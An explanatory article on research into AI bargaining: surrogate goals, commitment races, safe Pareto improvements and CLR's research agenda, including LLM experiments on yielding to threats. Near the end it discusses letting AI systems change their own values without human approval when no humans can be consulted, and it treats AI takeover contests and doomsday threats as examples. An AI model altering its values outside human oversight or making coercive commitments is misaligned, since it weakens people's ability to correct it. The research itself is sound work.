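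This can happen without anyone planning it. If many merchants compete, those whose guards happen to resist more will earn more and gradually displace the others. Kovarik points out that the same process that drives off bandits could also drive off an armed group that does something useful, such as keeping a forest safe.

Oesterheld replied that this problem was already known and can often be avoided. An agent that changes its own goals will make all its later decisions with the new goals, so it has no reason to become more stubborn. Two people could also send lawyers to negotiate and pay them according to how well they do under the surrogate goals. A client might ask the lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer would lose money by obeying. Oesterheld conceded that clients might choose more aggressive lawyers in the first place.

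Another commenter argued that the merchant should promise to work out how the guards would respond if only real weapons existed, and then stick to that policy. The commenter thought bandits should switch to harmless weapons only in return for this stronger promise. Kovarik agreed that the promise would solve the problem but had no idea how to make it, because a world where nobody had thought of surrogate goals might be very different from this one.

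This dispute affects when AI systems should adopt surrogate goals. DiGiovanni notes that surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already cares about the surrogate goal when it decides how hard to bargain has something to lose from threats against that goal. If it decides before adopting the goal, it can be reckless because it expects those threats to be harmless.

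Kovarik also wondered why people don't already use surrogate goals, and suggested that they may do something similar without noticing, as when an argument leads to shouting rather than a fistfight. The commenter's explanation was that people are bad at credible commitment and at acting as if they had different goals. If that is right, the lack of human examples is weak evidence about AI systems that are better at both.

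### Tests on language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) carried out what they believe is the first experimental work on the idea in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. The surrogate goal they used was to prevent people from burning money. In one scenario, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. In the default threat, the company says that if the owner refuses, it will spend a certain sum spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate threat, it says it will burn the same sum of its own money.

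The researchers used GPT-4 to write 101 such scenarios and corrected them by hand. They sampled each model 20 times per scenario to estimate how often it gave in. A successful method would make a model give in to the surrogate threat exactly as often as it originally gave in to the default threat.

They compared four methods:

- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
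- Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, taught GPT-3.5 to respond to both kinds of threat in the same way. The researchers trained on 69 scenarios and tested on the other 32.
- A three-step method asked a model whether a message contained a surrogate threat, had it translate any such threat into the matching default threat, and then asked for a response to the translation.
- A variant of the three-step method used a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

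The three steps take place in separate conversations, so the model that finally responds receives only a threat to spread rumours. It cannot refuse on the grounds that burning money is harmless. If the detection and translation are perfect, its response to a surrogate threat has to match its response to a default threat.

Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, the three-step method was nearly as good, and the simple prompt did much worse. This ranking held across the models tested. GPT-3.5 learned better from its own earlier responses than from those of the stronger GPT-4.

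To check for side effects, Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 1,216 more scenarios in which a model could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat. The three-step method shifted the models' choices by at most about 1–5%, depending on the model, and fine-tuning shifted them by about 9%. The simple prompt shifted them by a little over 5% when models reasoned before answering, and by more than 10% when they did not. It also sharply lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on some standard tests, apparently because the model more often refused to answer. The three-step method had the fewest side effects overall, as expected, since it changes a model's behaviour only when it detects a surrogate threat.

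The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results may not apply to current ones. Newer models might follow a simple prompt much better, but they might also notice sooner that the surrogate threat is harmless. GPT-3.5 refused to translate so often that the three-step method produced results for only 55 of its 101 scenarios. The researchers also had to tell the models to ignore pointless threats, because in early trials even strong models often gave in to them as readily as to real ones.

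The scenarios were also simple, in that each surrogate threat had an obvious counterpart and the model could only give in or refuse. In a scenario that let a restaurant owner answer a smear campaign with advertising, the equivalent response to burning money would be unclear.

The experiment tests how the target responds, not whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and choose to threaten it. The three-step method may make the goal easier to believe in, because the code connecting its steps is short and a threatener could read it. But the threatener would still have to trust the language models that detect and translate threats, and would need assurance that the target won't switch the code off once a threat arrives.

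## When commitments cause conflict, and how CLR proposes to prevent it

Leskelä expects AI systems to find it easier to make credible promises than credible threats. Most ways of proving an intention require work from the other side, such as inspecting a system or helping to build an arbitrator. A trading partner has a reason to do that work, but the target of a threat has little reason to, because it would rather not hear the threat. In *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä compares this to human law, where a kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract to kill the hostages if nobody pays. A shared arbitrator might also have a basic rule against aggression, so that nobody could use it for extortion.

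Leskelä's exception is simple automatic devices, which suit destructive threats because a target can understand them with little effort.

### Can a target refuse to listen?

In the earlier example, a threatener demanded 3 and threatened damage that would leave the target worse off by 10 and the threatener by 1. Suppose the threatener binds itself first and the target then gives in with probability *q*. The threatener gains 3*q* − (1 − *q*) on average, which is positive if *q* is above 25%. If the target never examines threats and never gives in, the threatener is certain to lose 1. Leskelä grants that a threatener could bind itself anyway, but calls this unwise.

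However, a threatener that wrongly expects the target to listen will still commit, and the target then loses 10 to a threat it never examined. Ignoring threats is also hard to sustain. Once the target thinks an unverified threat is more than 30% likely to be real, giving in and losing 3 is better on average than refusing. The threatener therefore needs only to communicate a plausible claim. It might also publish evidence that anyone can check in moments, or send it through a channel that the target needs for trade. Leskelä's asymmetry is plausible while verification is laborious, but it would weaken as verification became easier.

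### Demands that add up to more than everything

Commitments can also cause a disaster even when both sides only want a good deal. DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may commit before discovering that their demands add up to 120%.

An obvious remedy is for each system to promise to back down if the demands clash. In an invented example, the resource is worth 100 and conflict leaves each side with 10. Each system can be firm and insist on 60, or be flexible and settle for what is left. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

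| | B is firm | B is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| A is firm | 10, 10 | 60, 40 |
| A is flexible | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

If B can see that A will back down, B does best by being firm, and A gets only 40. DiGiovanni suggests that AI systems might reject the promise for this reason. If A doesn't know what B will do, A does better by being firm as long as it thinks B is less than 25% likely to be firm. B can reason the same way, in which case both are firm and each gets 10.

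### The race to commit first

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how this can become a race among agents that choose only by expected consequences and do not care how a situation came about. Kokotajlo calls them both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and give in to credible threats themselves unless their reputation matters enough. Whoever commits first can therefore control what the others do.

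An agent commits "first" here if it does so before learning about the other's commitment, regardless of which came earlier in time. An agent could lose the race just by working out what its rival has committed to, so it is under pressure to commit before it has thought carefully.

In Kokotajlo's main example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies, then meet years later and go to war because they define bullying differently. One counts as bullying any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, which is the outcome that maximizes the product of both sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

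Two reasonable bargaining rules can conflict. Suppose A and B can each gain at most 10. B can have its full 10 as long as A takes no more than 5, and each further unit for A reduces B's gain by 2. The Nash solution gives A 5 and B 10, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each about 6.7. If each side has committed to the rule that favours it, each regards the other's demand as bullying.

One objection is that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo replies that AI systems could make devastating commitments by changing their code, that some would be hard to retaliate against, and that people do behave this way in anarchy. A second objection is that an AI gullible enough to rush into commitments would fall for many other silly arguments and be harmless. Kokotajlo hopes so but would not count on it. He is also not certain that commitment races are a big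 problem.

A LessWrong post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), proposed that an AI could resist its rival's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the rival. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between demands from escalating into disaster.

### Why not leave the problem to the AI systems?

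Greater intelligence would not necessarily prevent conflict. Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues that even a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev could have failed to resolve the Cuban Missile Crisis. Several agreements may be better for both sides than war, but each side prefers a different one, and no rule of rationality determines which one to choose.

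The systems could try to agree on a rule for choosing, but each rule favours one side, so they would have to bargain over the rule. Torges calls this "incompatibility problems all the way down". Their developers might also have already locked in incompatible commitments. Torges suggests that advanced systems might reason their way to terms both find acceptable, but sees no guarantee that training will produce such systems.

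Torges thinks today's developers are better placed than AI systems to agree on a rule because they know less about who would benefit. Suppose one rule would split a resource 60–40, another would split it 40–60, and having no rule would lead to a conflict that leaves each side with 10. A system that knows which rule favours it gets 20 more if that rule is chosen. Developers who think either rule is equally likely to favour them expect 50 from each, so they care only about agreeing on one. This advantage would fade as developers got better forecasts, including from their own AI systems.

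Developers could build a single joint system or train separate systems to be compatible. Torges suggests tournaments between different laboratories' systems, or requirements to test each new system against existing ones in isolation. But developers in a close race might make incompatible choices before seeing what the others have done.

### A model of bargaining with commitments

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) sets out a framework for studying these problems. In the framework, two AI systems decide before a time *T* how they will bargain, and they bargain after *T*.

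After *T*, each system credibly reports its demand and what it will do if bargaining fails, such as walking away or fighting. If the demands are compatible, the systems divide the resource accordingly. If they have committed to incompatible demands, each does what it said it would do if bargaining failed.

In this phase, each system follows a program that can respond to the other system's program. For instance, A's program might demand everything if A can prove that B would eventually accept this. Otherwise, it might accept no less than 50% and fight if they disagree. *T* is the moment when each system knows which program the other has committed to.

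Before *T*, a system can think, develop new abilities, or commit to a program. It can also make a partial commitment, which narrows its later choices but lets it learn more before settling the rest. For example, it might hand future decisions to a successor with a surrogate goal, or adopt strong norms of impartial bargaining in a document that others can audit.

A system can also open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments. Suppose A wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet commit to it credibly. B might rush to commit to a high demand, but only if it expects this to influence A. A closes its channel to try to show B that rushing would be pointless. This is the same defence as refusing to examine a threat, and it carries a similar risk, because B may close its channel too.

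Checking the other system before committing can also be risky. In the forum version of *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni notes that a program could respond to whether the other system checked it first. A could therefore demand more from a B that looked, assuming that B looked because it was willing to adapt.

The model does not assume that the systems can read each other's source code, or that they correctly predict each other's choices. It leaves open whether one system can force another to verify a commitment, and Leskelä's claim about threats depends on that.

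The model assumes that every commitment the systems make is fully credible and that they have no private information. Leskelä doubted that AI systems would find it so easy to make credible commitments. DiGiovanni accepts that reality will be messier, but does not expect this to qualitatively change the most promising ways of preventing conflict. The assumption is also weaker than it sounds, since systems that are bad at making commitments would have few to choose from. But the model leaves out cases where one side makes a serious threat and the other thinks it is a bluff.

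### Safe Pareto improvements

DiGiovanni's preferred remedy is the safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea. Surrogate goals are one kind of SPI.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give a general definition. Let **p** be the pair of programs that two agents would originally have used, and let *U*ᵢ(**p**) be agent *i*'s payoff from them. A transformation **f** replaces these programs with a new pair, **f**(**p**). It is an SPI if, for every possible **p** and for both agents,

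*U*ᵢ(**f**(**p**)) ≥ *U*ᵢ(**p**),

and if at least one agent does strictly better for at least one **p**. The agents don't need to predict how they would have bargained or agree on what is fair, because the inequality holds for every original pair.

For example, two sides could replace a war with a lottery that has the same odds. In the earlier dispute over territory, fighting immediately was worth 0.4 to each side. A lottery with the same 50% odds would be worth 0.5 to each, because neither would suffer the losses of a war. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a historical precedent.

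Another kind of SPI uses renegotiation programs. Each agent keeps its original program but adds a procedure for avoiding the worst result:

1. If the other side does not use a renegotiation program, follow the original program.
2. If it does, work out what the two original programs would do against each other.
3. If they would clash, propose an outcome that is better for both. Accept it if the other side proposes the same one, and otherwise let the original result stand.

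In DiGiovanni's example, A and B are negotiating over the values of an AI system that will succeed them. A demands a 50% share. B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands are incompatible, so B triggers the device. With renegotiation programs, they make the same demands, but both propose that, if they disagree, each will try to take over without using doomsday devices.

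If, for example, each side would lose 100 from the device and gain 20 on average from the takeover contest, having the contest instead leaves each 120 better off. They still fight, and they have not agreed on how to share anything. If one had proposed a lottery and the other a takeover contest, the proposals would not have matched and B would have triggered the device.

### Why agents might still refuse

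The definition of an SPI compares results for a fixed pair of original programs. But agents who know that an SPI will make conflict less harmful may choose more aggressive original programs, as in Kovarik's caravan example.

In the earlier table, conflict left each side with 10, and A preferred to be firm if it thought B was less than 25% likely to be firm. If an SPI raises the conflict payoff to 30, A prefers to be firm whenever that probability is below 50%. If this change leads two systems to be firm when both would otherwise have been flexible, each gets 30 instead of 50.

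B might therefore join an SPI only if A demands the same as it would have if B had not joined, a condition DiGiovanni calls participation independence. If A demands 60% either way, B loses no bargaining power by joining. But if A would demand 60% when B joins and only 50% when B doesn't, B has a reason to stay out.

This condition does not remove the temptation entirely. A might demand 60% whether or not B joins, but only because it set that demand expecting B to join. If A had known in advance that B would stay out, it would have demanded 50%. A stricter requirement, which DiGiovanni calls foreknowledge independence, rules this out. Researchers disagree about whether it is necessary.

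Agents may also want different SPIs. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024) gives an example in which one side will accept only a lottery with the same odds as the war it replaces, while the other insists on 50–50 odds. The two sides then have to bargain again, this time over which lottery to use.

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. In their example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to A's owner and 1 to B's, slot 2 is worth 1 to A's owner and 3 to B's, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, no meeting happens and both owners get 0. A may insist on slot 1 and B on slot 2 because each expects the other to yield. With renegotiation, they can fall back to slot 3, where each owner gets as much as they would have got by giving in.

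The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, each agent prefers to be willing to renegotiate at least to this level, the lowest payoff it could get from any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. The guarantee is modest because, when two sides are dividing 100, a side that gives in completely can get 0. The result therefore rules out the doomsday device, but the two sides could still waste the whole 100. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that no stronger guarantee is possible in general under their assumptions.

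Those assumptions are the main weakness. Macé and colleagues called the ones about beliefs mild, but DiGiovanni treats them as open to challenge in the 2026 agenda. A must expect that its willingness to renegotiate will not make B bargain harder. The argument for this is that A can withhold the fallback if B bargains harder for that reason. But B might rely on a crude signal, such as whether A uses SPIs at all, and be more aggressive towards everyone who uses them.

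The 2024 procedure also offers the fallback too freely. In the scheduling example, B's owner gets 1 from giving in and 1 from the fallback, so if the fallback is certain, B can hold out without leaving its owner worse off. DiGiovanni thinks making the offer conditional would fix this, but has not yet confirmed this formally.

The proof also assumes that the agents commit independently. Unpublished work at CLR suggests that the core argument may hold without this assumption, though DiGiovanni wants to check it more carefully. Finally, each agent must be able to verify how the other's program would have responded to different programs. This would be difficult with the hard-to-read systems that worried Leskelä. A surrogate goal might be easier to verify, because the other side may only need to confirm that the goal has changed.

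Other researchers are looking for SPIs that need different kinds of commitment. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study promises whose violation others can detect afterwards. Such promises could be easier to verify, but without an authority to punish violations, agents would need another reason to keep them.

In November 2026, Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* extended an approach based on "token games". Players settle a dispute through a stand-in game whose moves have no effect of their own, after committing to real actions that depend on its result. The stand-in has the same strategic structure as the original dispute, so players should expect to play it the same way, but its results are better for everyone. Players can build such games in more ways if they can destroy some of their own payoff,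 pay each other, or make insurance-like contracts with outsiders. These methods substantially outperformed earlier ones in the paper's experiments.

### CLR's plan to keep the option open

DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use SPIs by default, but does not think this is certain enough to rely on. CLR's April 2026 agenda is therefore meant to stop early AI systems, or the people directing them, from ruling SPIs out by mistake.

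Developers might sensibly forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. But if a war between AI systems then killed everyone, nobody could approve a surrogate goal that might prevent further harm. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't consult any humans. The exception would need care, since a badly aligned system might misuse it.

CLR plans to collect scenarios like this and, if possible, turn them into a short checklist for developers and AI systems. It also wants to explain in accessible terms why AI companies should keep SPIs available when this takes little effort. Finally, it plans to prepare for AI systems to do some of the research, with a benchmark to show which tasks they can handle. In CLR's experience, current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even when given substantial background material.

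The planned evaluations would test whether models recommend irreversible commitments, overlook SPIs where they would clearly help, or misunderstand what an SPI is. They would also test whether models investigate alternatives before a high-stakes decision when they have the time and tools. CLR intends to start with conversations, then move on to negotiations between AI agents and more realistic simulations. DiGiovanni warns that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of cases and results from current models may not apply to later ones.

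*Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) is the first published account of this work. According to its abstract, it covers a suggested workflow, next steps, and a rough description of which behaviours are unambiguously bad. The abstract includes no findings about how models behave.

CLR has few people for this work, and its *Summer Update 2026* describes progress as "bottlenecked by our very limited capacity". One of CLR's eight summer fellows was working on SPIs, while six were studying the personalities of AI models. To find more researchers, CLR scheduled a four-week online course on SPIs for August 2026 and planned to hire for research roles in the area.
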